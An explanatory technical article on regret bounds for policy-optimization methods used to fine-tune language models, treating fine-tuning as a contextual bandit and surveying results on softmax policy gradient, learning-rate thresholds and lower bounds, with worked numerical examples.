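# Regret guarantees for the policy-optimization methods that fine-tune language models

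## What does it mean to treat fine-tuning as a contextual bandit, and what is regret?

Policy optimization is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Policy optimization starts with a policy, tries it out, shifts probability toward the actions that seem to have done better, and repeats. Developers use these methods to fine-tune large language models, adjusting a model that can already continue text until people or automatic checkers score its answers more highly.

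Theorists often judge a learning method by its regret, which is the total reward it loses over the course of learning compared with the best policy. A regret guarantee is a theorem that caps this total for every problem of a given kind. Until 2026 nobody had proved the best possible guarantee for a policy-optimization method in the simplest model of fine-tuning, the contextual bandit with general function approximation.

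### Prompt, response, score

A gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, learns what each machine pays only by playing it, and loses money on the poor ones along the way. In a contextual bandit, the learner (an algorithm) also gets some information before each choice. In each of T rounds, it sees a context, picks one of A actions and observes the outcome of that action alone. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of news recommendation, where the context describes the reader and the articles on offer, and the site gets feedback only on the article it displayed.

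Fine-tuning can be described the same way. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, the score is the reward, and the language model is the policy, since it gives every possible response a probability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls its set-up "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt". Its reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts from users of OpenAI's interface, with no human labels. The model wrote a response, a reward model returned a single number, and the episode ended. The team had trained the reward model, a separate network, on human rankings of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The reinforcement-learning stage also subtracted a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a term the plain bandit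 doesn't have.

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so one could equally treat each token as an action. Wolfe compares the two views in *REINFORCE*, a practical guide to these methods. In the token-by-token view, the situation after each step is the prompt plus the text so far, and the only randomness comes from the model's choices. Most training also gives no reward until the response is complete. Under those two conditions, treating the whole response as a single action loses little, and Wolfe considers the bandit view "quite fitting". The drawback is that A, the number of actions, becomes the number of possible texts. The bandit view also fits less well for an agent that runs a command, reads the result and acts again, because a bandit cannot represent the environment's response between actions.

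Fine-tuning is easier than the standard contextual bandit in one respect, because a developer can score several responses to the same prompt, whereas the standard bandit allows only one action each round. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses the running example of a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but never how the same patient would have responded to another. Feedback in fine-tuning is still partial, because sampling and scoring take computation and nobody can score every possible text. Some fine-tuning methods draw several responses to each prompt.

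### Regret by hand

Write r(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Many theoretical papers use losses; a loss is one minus a reward.) A policy π gives action a the probability π(a | x). The gap of an action is the expected reward that one gives up by taking it instead of the best action for the same context:

Δ(x, a) = r(x, best action for x) − r(x, a)

To get the one-round regret of a policy, average the gap over the contexts that arrive and over the policy's own choices:

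R(π) = average over x of Σₐ π(a | x) · Δ(x, a)

A learner changes its policy as it goes. If it uses policy πₜ in round t, and the context in that round is xₜ, its regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a | xₜ) · Δ(xₜ, a)

Attias and colleagues use this form. It contains only expected rewards, so a lucky or unlucky score in a single round makes no difference, and no term can be negative.

For example, suppose users send only two prompts, equally often. One asks for the capital of Australia and the other for its largest city. The model chooses among three responses, whose expected rewards are shown below. It follows a fixed policy that, for each prompt, gives the correct response the highest probability, but not probability 1.

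| Prompt | Response | Expected reward | Gap | Probability | Probability × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | "Canberra" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Capital | "Sydney" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Capital | "I am not sure" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Largest city | "Canberra" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Largest city | "Sydney" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Largest city | "I am not sure" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

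The policy's expected reward is 0.34 below the best policy's on the first prompt and 0.18 below it on the second. Each prompt arrives half the time, so R(π) = 0.26. Averaging the rewards first gives the same result. The policy earns 0.56 and 0.72 on the two prompts, an average of 0.64, which is 0.26 below the best policy's 0.9. If the learner never changes this policy, its expected regret after 1,000 rounds is 260.

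The benchmark is demanding because it picks the best response to each prompt separately. A policy that had to give the same answer to both prompts could earn an average reward of at most 0.5, so it would fall short of the benchmark by at least 0.4 per round on average, however long it trained.

### What the learner has to assume

With two prompts and three responses, a learner could try each of the six pairs many times, but real prompts rarely repeat. Levy and Mansour (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, point out that the learner then cannot achieve regret that grows more slowly than T unless it can assume something about how rewards on one prompt relate to rewards on another.

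Theorists usually assume a class F of candidate functions, each of which predicts a loss for every pair of context and action. They call this function approximation, and it is "general" when F may be any class, not only, say, the linear functions. Realizability is the further assumption that F contains the true expected loss, ℓ(x, a) = 1 − r(x, a). This is a strong assumption, and the Australian example shows what can happen when it fails. Suppose F contains only functions that ignore the prompt. If the learner samples all responses evenly, the best fit in F approaches an expected reward of 0.5 for "Canberra", 0.5 for "Sydney" and 0.4 for "I am not sure". A learner that acts on this fit keeps incurring regret of 0.4 a round, however much data it collects.

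A regression oracle is a procedure that returns the function in F that best fits the data collected so far. In the standard version, least squares, the oracle takes all past rounds and returns

f̂ₜ = the f in F with the smallest Σₛ (f(xₛ, aₛ) − observed loss in round s)²

where s runs from 1 to t. Treating this step as a black box lets theorists separate the problem of fitting a predictor, for which machine learning has good tools, from the problem of choosing what to try.

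The oracle's accuracy has a catch, and much of the theory turns on it. Attias and colleagues require that, after every round t,

Σₛ (average over x of Σₐ πₛ(a | x) · (f̂ₜ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a))²) ≤ a fixed bound

and they prove that least squares over a finite class satisfies this, with probability at least 1 − δ, for a bound of order log(|F|/δ). The policies that collected the data appear as weights. Suppose that the bound is 10 and that for 1,000 rounds the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 on the first prompt. That pair then carries a total weight of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 150, so the squared error on it is at most 10/150, and the prediction is off by at most 0.26. Had the probability been 0.001, the weight would be 0.5 and the squared error could be as large as 20. Since no error on this scale can exceed 1, that amounts to no constraint. The oracle can be as wrong as it likes about a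 response that the model almost never gives, and that response may be the best one.

### Orders of growth

Regret of order T means that the average loss per round does not shrink. A fixed policy has this kind of regret unless it is optimal, and a learner can have it too. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two actions and no context. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better by 1/4 on average. A greedy learner tries each action once and then always takes the one with the higher average reward. With probability 1/4, the better action gives 0 on its first trial, so its average stays at 0 and the learner never tries it again. The expected regret is therefore at least about T/16, although a few more trials of each action would probably have shown which was better.

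If regret grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. With a regret of exactly √T, the average would be 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The optimal regret for contextual bandits, which is of order √(A·T·log|F|) up to logarithmic factors, grows with T in this way. Regret of order log T is far smaller. With a regret of exactly ln T, the average would be about 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.0009 after 10,000, and doubling the number of rounds would nearly halve it.

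The same algorithm can have both a square-root and a logarithmic regret bound. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove both in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* for UCB, an algorithm for bandits without contexts. UCB adds an allowance for uncertainty to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. Its expected regret is at most 8√(A·T·log(T²/δ)) whatever the gaps; here δ is a setting of the algorithm. It is also at most 10·log(T²/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior actions. The 1/Δ arises because telling an action with gap Δ from the best one takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials, and each trial adds Δ to the regret. This contribution rises to about √T when the gap shrinks to 1/√T. With a smaller gap, regret stays below √T even if the learner takes the wrong action in every round.

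So a log T bound is useful only when the gaps Δ are not tiny. For language models they may well be tiny, since two phrasings of the same answer can have almost the same expected score, and the sum of 1/Δ over many near-ties can be enormous. The square-root bound holds whatever the size of the gaps, so it seems more relevant to fine-tuning.

### Regret and other measures of success

Optimization theory often shows that a method converges to a stationary point, a policy at which the gradient of expected reward is zero and small adjustments make no difference. Such a policy can still have very high regret. A softmax policy keeps one adjustable number for each response and turns those numbers into probabilities. The gradient for a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose that, when asked for the capital, the policy answers "Sydney"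 with probability 0.998 and gives the other two responses 0.001 each. Its average reward is about 0.101. The gradient for "Canberra" is 0.001 × 0.799, or about 0.0008, and the other two gradients are about as close to zero. The policy is therefore near a stationary point, even though its regret grows by about 0.8 each round.

Final-policy error is the one-round regret R(π) of the policy that the learner hands over at the end. *Patterns, predictions, and actions (2021)*, a machine-learning textbook, contrasts it with regret, which counts every round of the experiment. A learner that tried the three Australian responses at random for 1,000 rounds would have an expected regret of 433, much worse than the fixed policy's 260. But it would also have tried each prompt-response pair about 167 times, which is ample for finding the best response to each prompt, so it could hand over a policy with almost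 no error. Sample complexity is the number of rounds a method needs before its final-policy error falls below a target ε.

The difference matters a great deal to a doctor, because the patients treated while the doctor is still learning count too. It seems to matter much less in fine-tuning. The responses a model writes during training go only to a scorer, so it isn't obvious why anyone should add up their shortfalls.

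The main answer is a short argument known as online-to-batch conversion. Suppose that the developer keeps all T policies from training and picks one of them uniformly at random. Policy πₜ depends only on what happened before round t, and the prompt in round t is a fresh draw, so the expected loss in that round equals the expected loss of πₜ on a new prompt. Averaging over the rounds gives

expected error of the random policy = (1/T) · Σₜ E[R(πₜ)] = E[Reg(T)] / T

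A bound on regret therefore also bounds the error of a policy the developer can ship. At the optimal rate, the expected error is of order √(A·log|F| / T), so reducing it to ε takes on the order of A·log|F| / ε² rounds. With three responses, a class of 1,000 functions and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,100 rounds, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors.

The equation concerns the average error of a randomly drawn policy, and a single draw can have a larger error. Chen and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the random policy is at most its expected value divided by δ. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF (2024)* has two versions of the conversion for learning from human feedback, one for numerical scores and one for comparisons between two responses. Both start from a regret bound that holds with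 high probability. The conversion works less well for bounds that depend on the gaps. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning (2022)* warns that one cannot simply turn such a bound into a sample complexity. Part of the difficulty is that the learner does not know the gaps, so it cannot use the bound to work out when to stop.

Developers usually ship the last checkpoint or the one that scores best on held-out prompts, rather than a random one. A low-regret guarantee carries over to the best-scoring checkpoint, apart from errors in the test that selects it, because the best of T policies is at least as good as their average. The guarantee does not carry over to the last checkpoint, because regret can be low even when the policy in the final round is bad.

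Low regret implies that the run contains a good policy, but a learner can also find a good policy despite high regret, as the random trials on the Australian prompts show. A regret guarantee is thus more than a developer strictly needs. It is still a natural requirement for a method that generates its training responses with the policy it is improving, because a policy that performs badly and seldom varies also collects poor data.

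### Four methods in use

REINFORCE is the simplest method that developers apply to language models, and it updates only the model itself. According to Wolfe, the current model writes a response to each prompt in a batch, a scorer rates the responses, and the algorithm subtracts an average reward from each score. It then makes responses that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the difference.

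Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used to fine-tune InstructGPT, also learns from scored responses that the current model has just written. It updates both the language model and a critic, a second network that predicts the reward from the text so far. It limits how much each update can change the model. PPO treats each token as an action.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no critic and updates only the language model. The current model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm favours those that score above the group average.

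Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a stored set of comparisons, each recording which of two responses to a prompt was preferred. It updates the language model directly on these comparisons and, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, skips fitting a reward model. The original version generates no new responses, so it has no rounds in which to incur regret, and only the error of its final policy can be analyzed. Xiong and colleagues also study an iterative version for which regret is meaningful, because it collects new comparisons as it trains.

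### The puzzle

Policy optimization is the standard way to fine-tune language models with rewards, but the first algorithms that theorists proved optimal for contextual bandits with general function approximation were of other kinds. Foster and Rakhlin leave policy-gradient methods out of their monograph. They note that existing guarantees for these methods require data that already covers the relevant situations, and that little is known about how the methods explore beyond small tables and linear models. For years it was therefore unclear whether policy optimization lacked something an optimal learner needs or whether no one had yet proved it optimal. Levy and Mansour published the first proof of the optimal rate for a policy-optimization algorithm in February 2026, but their algorithm needed an explicit bonus for rarely tried actions. Seven months later, Attias and colleagues proved the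 rate without the bonus.

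## How much regret does the plain softmax policy gradient suffer?

The softmax policy gradient, the simplest policy-optimization method, adjusts a softmax policy's scores, one per action, by gradient ascent, with no exploration bonus or fitted predictor. Theorists have studied its regret mostly without contexts, as if a language model received the same prompt in every round. Even in this setting, the regret depends heavily on the learning rate. The learning rates with proven guarantees depend on the gaps in expected reward between actions, which the learner doesn't know.

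### The update

Let θ(a) be the score of action a. The policy is

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum over all b of exp(θ(b)))

and its expected reward, v, is the sum over all b of π(b)·r(b). Raising θ(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)·(1 − π(a)) and reduces every other π(b) at the rate π(a)·π(b). Adding up the effects on v gives the gradient:

∂v/∂θ(a) = π(a)·(r(a) − v)

The learner cannot compute this, because it doesn't know r. Instead it samples an action aₜ, observes a reward Yₜ and changes the score of every action a by

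η·(1[a = aₜ] − π(a))·Yₜ

where 1[a = aₜ] is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others. The average of this change, over the choice of action and the noise in the reward, is exactly η times the gradient.

In the example about Australia's capital, the three responses start out equally likely and η = 0.1. If the model answers "I am not sure" and receives a reward of 0.4, the score of that response rises by 0.027 and the other two scores fall by 0.013 each. A positive reward always raises the score of the sampled response, even if the response is poor. "Canberra" gets ahead only because its score rises more each time the model samples it, by 0.06 compared with 0.007 for "Sydney".

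The gradient is close to zero for a response that the model almost never gives, as the policy that nearly always answers "Sydney" showed. Suppose the only responses are "Canberra" and "Sydney", with a gap of 0.8, and "Canberra" has a small probability p. The model tries "Canberra" in only a fraction p of the rounds, and because raising its score multiplies its probability, each increase in p is itself proportional to p. The probability therefore grows by about 2·η·Δ·p² per round. With η = 0.1, it takes about 6,300 rounds to go from 0.001 to one half, and more than six million to get there from one in a million. These figures assume the exact gradient, so the slow growth is not caused by sampling noise. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the sampled version can also be slow, with the expected one-round regret on some problems staying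 above 0.9·Δ for a number of rounds proportional to 1/p. An exponential update on a fitted predictor avoids this problem because it changes each score by η times the predicted loss, however rare the action is.

### With exact gradients

In 2020, Mei and colleagues analyzed a learner that knows the expected rewards and follows the exact gradient. They proved that its regret in round t falls like 1/t, so its total regret over T rounds grows like log T. Walton obtained a similar result in continuous time that same year.

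The core of the argument is short. Write R for the one-round regret, the best action's expected reward minus v. The gradient's component for the best action is that action's probability times R, so the whole gradient is at least that long. The surface of v also curves gently enough that a step with η ≤ 2/5 raises v by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. If the best action's probability never falls below c, then

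Rₜ₊₁ ≤ Rₜ − (η/2)·c²·Rₜ²

which implies Rₜ ≤ 2/(η·c²·t). Summing over t gives regret of order log T/(η·c²). When all the scores start equal, the exact gradient never lets the best action fall behind another one, so c is at least 1/A.

That last property fails when a problem has several steps. The value of an early action in the gradient then depends on what the current policy would do afterwards, so updates can make the right first step less likely until the later steps have improved. *Softmax policy gradient methods can take exponential time to converge* (Li et al., 2021) shows the resulting slowdown for exact gradients in multi-step problems, so its result does not apply to a bandit.

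Sharing parameters between actions can cause a worse failure, even in a bandit with exact gradients. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 12, 8 and 4. Their feature vectors are (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). Each action's score is a weighted sum of its two features, and the learner adjusts the two weights. Weights of 1.5 and 1 reproduce the rewards exactly, so there is no approximation error. Yet if the weights start at −3 and −1.2, the policy never converges to the best action.

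This happens because of the features. At those weights, the worst action has a probability of about 0.99 and the best about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the gradient mostly shifts probability from the worst action to the middle one by raising the second weight. Each unit of that weight adds 5 to the middle action's score and nothing to the best action's, so the best action's probability shrinks too fast for the gradient to raise it again. If each action had a separate score, the exact gradient would eventually recover, though slowly. A language model shares its parameters across all its responses, so a guarantee for separate scores does not automatically apply to it.

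### With sampled rewards

Sampling adds noise to every step. On average, a step with step size η raises expected reward by about η times the squared length of the gradient, but the noise reduces that gain by up to a constant times η². The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches the optimum, so with a constant η, a loss from noise that stayed fixed would eventually exceed the gain. The textbook remedy is to shrink η like 1/√t, which slows learning.

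Mei and colleagues found that the noise shrinks by itself. Once one action has nearly all the probability, the factor 1[a = aₜ] − π(a) is close to zero in almost every round. They proved that the average squared size of a sampled step is at most proportional to the length of the gradient, and that the curvature is too. The cost of the noise is then of order η² times the squared length of the gradient, and a sufficiently small constant η keeps it below the gain. For rewards between −1 and 1 they chose

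η = Δ² / (40·A^(3/2))

where Δ is here the smallest difference between any two expected rewards. With ten actions and Δ = 0.1, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

They then claimed regret of at most C·log T + 1, with C = 80·A^(3/2) / (Δ²·E[c²]), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has during the run. The proof shows that c is positive but not how small it can be, so the bound could not be calculated even if the theorem were correct. The argument also had a gap, which Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) reported as a potential problem in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* and repaired for two actions. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers the problem small and expects the corrected argument to give regret of order some power of log T.

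*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, drops the restriction on the learning rate but does not bound regret. It proves that with any constant η, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, provided that no two actions have the same expected reward. Even with a large η, the algorithm cannot settle on one action and never sample another. If it sampled the same action a in every round, the factor 1 − π(a) in the update would shrink as π(a) approached 1, so the total probability of the other actions would fall no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so the algorithm will eventually sample another action. The paper uses this to show that the algorithm must also sample the best action infinitely often, after which the average updates favour that action.

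Convergence with probability 1 puts no limit on how long a run can take to converge, so expected regret can still be large. One experiment used four actions with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ran the algorithm ten times at each of four learning rates, for a million rounds each time. Every run converged quickly with η at 1 or 10, but one run with η = 100 and three with η = 1,000 were still far from the optimum at the end. A one-in-ten chance of losing 0.15 a round, the gap between the two best actions, for a million rounds adds 15,000 to the expected regret, even if every such run recovers later.

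Subtracting the average of past rewards as a baseline, much as REINFORCE does, doesn't change the average update. In the analysis by Mei and colleagues, the baseline improves only the constants, by reducing the range of the rewards. In their simulations with ten actions and a poor starting policy, it slowed learning. The policy chose an inferior action most of the time, so the baseline settled near that action's reward, and the best action's probability rose less each time the algorithm tried it.

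### Two actions and a sharp threshold

With two actions the picture is nearly complete, thanks to Baudry and colleagues. Let p be the probability of the better action. The one-round regret is Δ·(1 − p), which they split using the identity

1 − p = p·(1 − p) + (1 − p)²

The average update raises the better action's score by η·Δ·p·(1 − p) each round, and that score can grow only logarithmically with T. The first part of the regret is therefore of order (log T)/η for any learning rate η. The second part, called the failure regret, is large only if the better action's probability stays low for a long time, so it depends on whether η is small enough to prevent that.

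The threshold is close to Δ. Suppose the better action gives a reward of 1 or −1, with an average of 0.1, and the other always gives 0. A reward of 0 changes no scores, so only trials of the better action change the policy. Its first four trials all give −1 with probability 0.45⁴, or about 4%. At η = 1, those four results reduce the probability of choosing it from 0.5 to about 0.002, so the next trial takes about 500 rounds on average. At η = 0.05, the same results reduce the probability only to 0.45.

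For rewards between −1 and 1 and a learning rate η slightly below Δ, the regret is at most about log T/(2η) plus a constant. With Δ = 0.1, η = 0.08 and a million rounds, the full bound is about 105. When η is above Δ, the regret in the example with rewards of 1 and −1 is at least about T^(1 − Δ/η), ignoring logarithmic factors. With Δ still at 0.1, this lower bound is roughly √T for η = 0.2 and T^0.9 for η = 1.

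A learner that doesn't know Δ can set η = √(log T/T). If the gap is large compared with η, the logarithmic bound applies. If not, even choosing the wrong action in every round adds little regret, as with UCB. Either way the regret is of order √(T·log T), so for two actions the plain gradient is nearly optimal without any bonus.

Baudry and colleagues could not extend the full analysis to more actions, but they showed that logarithmic regret requires η to shrink at least as fast as 1/A. When all inferior actions have the same gap, they proved logarithmic regret for η up to roughly 2Δ/(A + 2). They conjectured that the critical rate in the general case is of order Δ/A.

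### Two good actions among many bad ones

The conjecture leaves out a difficulty that arises only with three or more actions. Call the best action 1. The average change in its lead over another action a, the difference θ(1) − θ(a), is

η·[π(a)·Δ(a) + (π(1) − π(a))·R]

The first term in the brackets is always positive. The second is negative whenever action 1 has less probability than a, and its magnitude grows with R, the policy's current one-round regret. With two actions, R is so small that the sum stays positive. But when many terrible actions still have most of the probability, R is large. Both good actions are then much better than the policy's average, and the one the policy already favours rises faster because the algorithm samples it more often, so a small accidental lead grows.

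*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) works out the consequences in a continuous-time model, which replaces the round-by-round randomness with a diffusion that has the same average change and variance. The later Lyapunov paper extends the upper bound to discrete rounds.

A rough calculation shows which learning rates are safe. Let Δmin and Δmax be the smallest and largest gaps of the inferior actions. When action 1 is behind a by a small amount z, the bracket is about π(a)·(Δ(a) − z·R). It stays positive while z is below Δ(a)/R, which in the worst case is only Δmin/Δmax. Action 1's lead over a behaves like a random walk with an upward drift of order η·π(a)·Δ(a) and a variance of order η²·π(a) per round. The probability that such a walk ever drops by z is about exp(−Δ(a)·z/η), up to constants in the exponent. For this to be below 1/T in the worst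 case, η must be of order Δmin²/(Δmax·log T).

The theorem for ordinary rounds has the same form. If

η ≤ Δmin² / (120·Δmax·log(A·T))

then the expected regret is of order A·log A·log T/η. The proof tracks the best action's score. The scores always add up to zero, and with high probability none falls below about −log T, because an action with a very low score is so rare that its score hardly moves. The best score therefore cannot rise above about A·log T. On average it rises by η·π(1)·R each round, so the sum of π(1)·R over all rounds is at most of order A·log T/η. With a safe learning rate, π(1) stays above a constant times 1/A, and dividing by it gives regret of order A²·log T/η. Lattimore reduces A² to A·log A by taking into account that π(1) grows as the score does.

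For a million rounds, ten actions, Δmin = 0.1 and Δmax = 1, the theorem requires η to be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The bound is then about 6 × 10⁷ before the hidden constant. Regret over a million rounds cannot exceed a million, so the theorem gives no information in this case. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound would not fall below the number of rounds, T, until T exceeded about 10⁸.

Lattimore calls the condition on the learning rate "disappointing". At a rate that meets it, the policy hardly moves, so a loose proof is only part of the problem. Suppose that two of ten actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0.9 and the other eight have mean reward 0. After a million rounds of the average update, the policy still puts about 70% of its probability on those eight actions, and the regret is roughly 760,000. The optimal square-root rate for a bandit without contexts, √(A·T), gives about 3,200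 for the same number of actions and rounds.

With a larger η, the algorithm would learn faster on that problem but would sometimes choose the wrong one of the two good actions. Lattimore's lower bound uses the same gaps, (0, Δ, 1, ..., 1), in the continuous-time model. Only the two good actions have noisy rewards. By the theorem, the expected regret is of order Δ·T, and so linear in T, if the number of actions A is at least a constant times log(T/Δ) and η lies between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by A.

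At the start, the two good actions have nearly equal scores, and both scores rise as the bad actions lose probability. Any difference between the two scores grows exponentially while the bad actions still have non-negligible probability. Action 1's small true advantage contributes about 2Δ to the initial difference, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about √η. If √η is well above Δ, the noise determines which action gets ahead. By the time the bad actions have negligible probability, one good action has nearly all the probability. With constant probability this is the worse one, and action 1 is left with a probability of at most about 1/T. The algorithm then faces a two-action problem from an extremely bad start, and with probability at least one half it doesn't recover within T rounds.

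Lattimore's informal version of the argument treats the early difference as a normal random variable with mean 2Δ and standard deviation √η, up to a common factor. Under this approximation, with Δ = 0.1, the chance that the wrong action gets ahead rises from about 2% at η = 0.01 to 16% at η = 0.04, and is close to one half at much larger learning rates. These figures are only rough, since the theorem leaves its constants unspecified.

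Lattimore believes the diffusion approximates ordinary rounds well but does not prove it, so how far this result carries over to them is partly open. Simulations of the ordinary algorithm on the same problem, with Δ = 0.002, illustrate the effect, but a version with only three actions suggested that the effect needs more than three. The arrangement seems plausible for a language model, since two good answers may well be nearly tied among a great many bad ones. However, each wrong choice between those two adds only Δ to the regret.

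### A larger learning rate, at a price

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, July 2026) proved logarithmic regret for learning rates up to about Δmin/A, in line with the conjecture by Baudry and colleagues. The proof covers both the diffusion and ordinary rounds and assumes a single best action. With ten actions and Δmin = 0.1, it allows a learning rate η of about 0.009, more than a thousand times the rate in Lattimore's theorem.

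The new bound is consistent with the lower bound, even though Δmin/A can be far above Δmin², because it includes a large term that does not grow with T. For rewards in [0, 1] and the same ten actions, the part that grows with T is only about 6,800 after a million rounds, while the constant part is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The constant part contains a factor of roughly (1 + 2Δmax/Δmin) raised to the power A − 1, so it grows exponentially with the number of actions. The lower bound applies when A is at least a constant times log(T/Δ), and at that size the exponential factor exceeds T. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the algorithm picking the wrong action and staying with it for a very long but finite time.

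Jia and Ouyang also proved that the diffusion converges to the best action at any constant learning rate when no two expected rewards are equal. They note that this does not imply logarithmic expected regret, because rare runs can still add too much to the average.

### One learning rate for all gaps

With two actions, a fixed η chosen using only T can give regret of order √(T·log T). Lattimore's lower bound rules this out for larger numbers of actions, at least in continuous time. The short deduction that follows is not in the paper.

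Fix η, and let the number of actions be a suitable multiple of log T. For small η, choose the problem in which Δ is as large as the lower bound allows, which is a constant times √η. The regret, of order Δ·T, is then of order T·√η. A very small η has a different cost. The average change in any score is at most η per round, and noise adds only about η·√t after t rounds, so for some fraction of 1/η rounds the policy stays close to uniform. If one action pays 1 and the others pay 0, the regret is of order 1/η, or of order T if that is smaller. The worst case for a given η is therefore at least of order

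max(T·√η, 1/η)

as long as 1/η is below T. The two terms are equal at η = T^(−2/3), where both are T^(2/3). Any other choice makes one of them larger.

The theorem's conditions allow this. At η = T^(−2/3), the corresponding Δ is of order T^(−1/3), so log(T/Δ) is of order log T, and η is far below the theorem's limit of a constant divided by A. Larger learning rates, up to that limit, also give regret of at least T^(2/3). Above the limit, the deduction relies on Lattimore's remark, stated without proof, that a longer argument would remove it.

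So in the continuous-time model, no fixed learning rate chosen without knowledge of the gaps achieves the optimal regret rate on every problem. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √(T·log T) is about 3,700, and the ratio between them grows with T. Lattimore's upper bound does not settle whether some fixed learning rate achieves T^(2/3) regret, because it does not cover problems in which Δmin is too small for the chosen η.

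A learning rate that changes during the run might do better. Lattimore suggests increasing it over time, since the tiny rate is needed mainly at the start, when the best action has no lead to protect it. The simulations in *Small steps no more* fit this suggestion, with small rates doing better early and large ones late. It is hard to know when to increase the rate, because the learner cannot observe the best action's lead without knowing which action is best.

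## Why did other contextual-bandit algorithms reach the optimal rate first?

A regression oracle's predictions can be badly wrong for actions that the learner rarely takes. The first efficient algorithms to reach the optimal rate with such an oracle use rules that keep every action's probability, or its bonus, high enough to correct those errors, and their proofs rely on this property. The exponential update of policy optimization has no such safeguard, so a wrong prediction can make an action extremely rare.

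### The lower bound

Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012), in *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards*, proved that every algorithm has, on some problem that satisfies realizability, an expected regret of at least order

√(A·T·log|F| / log A)

Their construction has M contexts, which arrive equally often. In each context, one action gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others give reward 1 with probability 1/2. The class F contains one function for every way of assigning a good action to each context, so |F| = A^M and M = log|F| / log A. Knowing the good action in one context doesn't help in another, so the learner faces M separate bandit problems of about T/M rounds each.

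The factor A appears because trying one action gives almost no information about the others. The factor M = log|F| / log A is the number of separate problems, one per context, that a class of this size can encode. The factor T comes from the noise. Distinguishing a mean of 1/2 + ε from a mean of 1/2 takes on the order of 1/ε² trials per action, or A/ε² rounds per context. If ε is a suitable multiple of √(A·M/T), the learner has too few rounds to do this and loses ε in a constant fraction of all T rounds, so its total regret is of order √(A·M·T). With ten actions, 1,000 functions and 30,000 rounds, there are three contexts, ε is about 0.03 and the regret is of order 950.

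The lower bound includes a division by log A that the best upper bounds lack, so the upper bounds are larger by a factor of √(log A), about 1.5 for ten actions. Calling √(A·T·log|F|) the optimal rate ignores this difference.

Some classes of reward functions are much easier than others. Agarwal and colleagues show that for any set of policies, one can choose the reward functions so that every wrong one predicts very badly. Their algorithm, Regressor Elimination, then discards all the wrong functions within a number of rounds proportional to log|F|, and its regret does not depend on A or T. The constant in the proof is a million, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

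Large gaps between actions do not guarantee lower regret in general. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) constructs a class of at most √(2T) functions with two actions, no noise and a gap of 1/4 in every context. Any algorithm still has expected regret of at least √T/16 on some problem in that class. The logarithmic bounds for bandits without contexts therefore do not extend to general function classes F, unless the regret is allowed to grow much faster than log|F| with the size of the class.

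### Optimal but too slow

EXP4, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, achieves regret of order √(A·T·log|Π|) against any finite set Π of policies. It keeps a weight for each policy, draws an action by weighted vote, then updates the weights exponentially. Each function in F defines a policy that takes the action with the lowest predicted loss, so EXP4 also reaches the optimal rate under realizability.

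However, EXP4 has to go through all the policies in every round. A predictor with only 100 on-off parameters gives a class of about 10³⁰ functions. The regret bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about 69, but the computing time depends on the number itself. Regressor Elimination has the same problem.

A regression oracle avoids the enumeration, since least squares is practical for many large classes. The simplest way to use the oracle is to take the action with the lowest predicted loss most of the time and a random action otherwise. Foster and Rakhlin note that this gives regret of order T^(2/3), because the learner spends as many of its random trials on unpromising actions as on promising ones.

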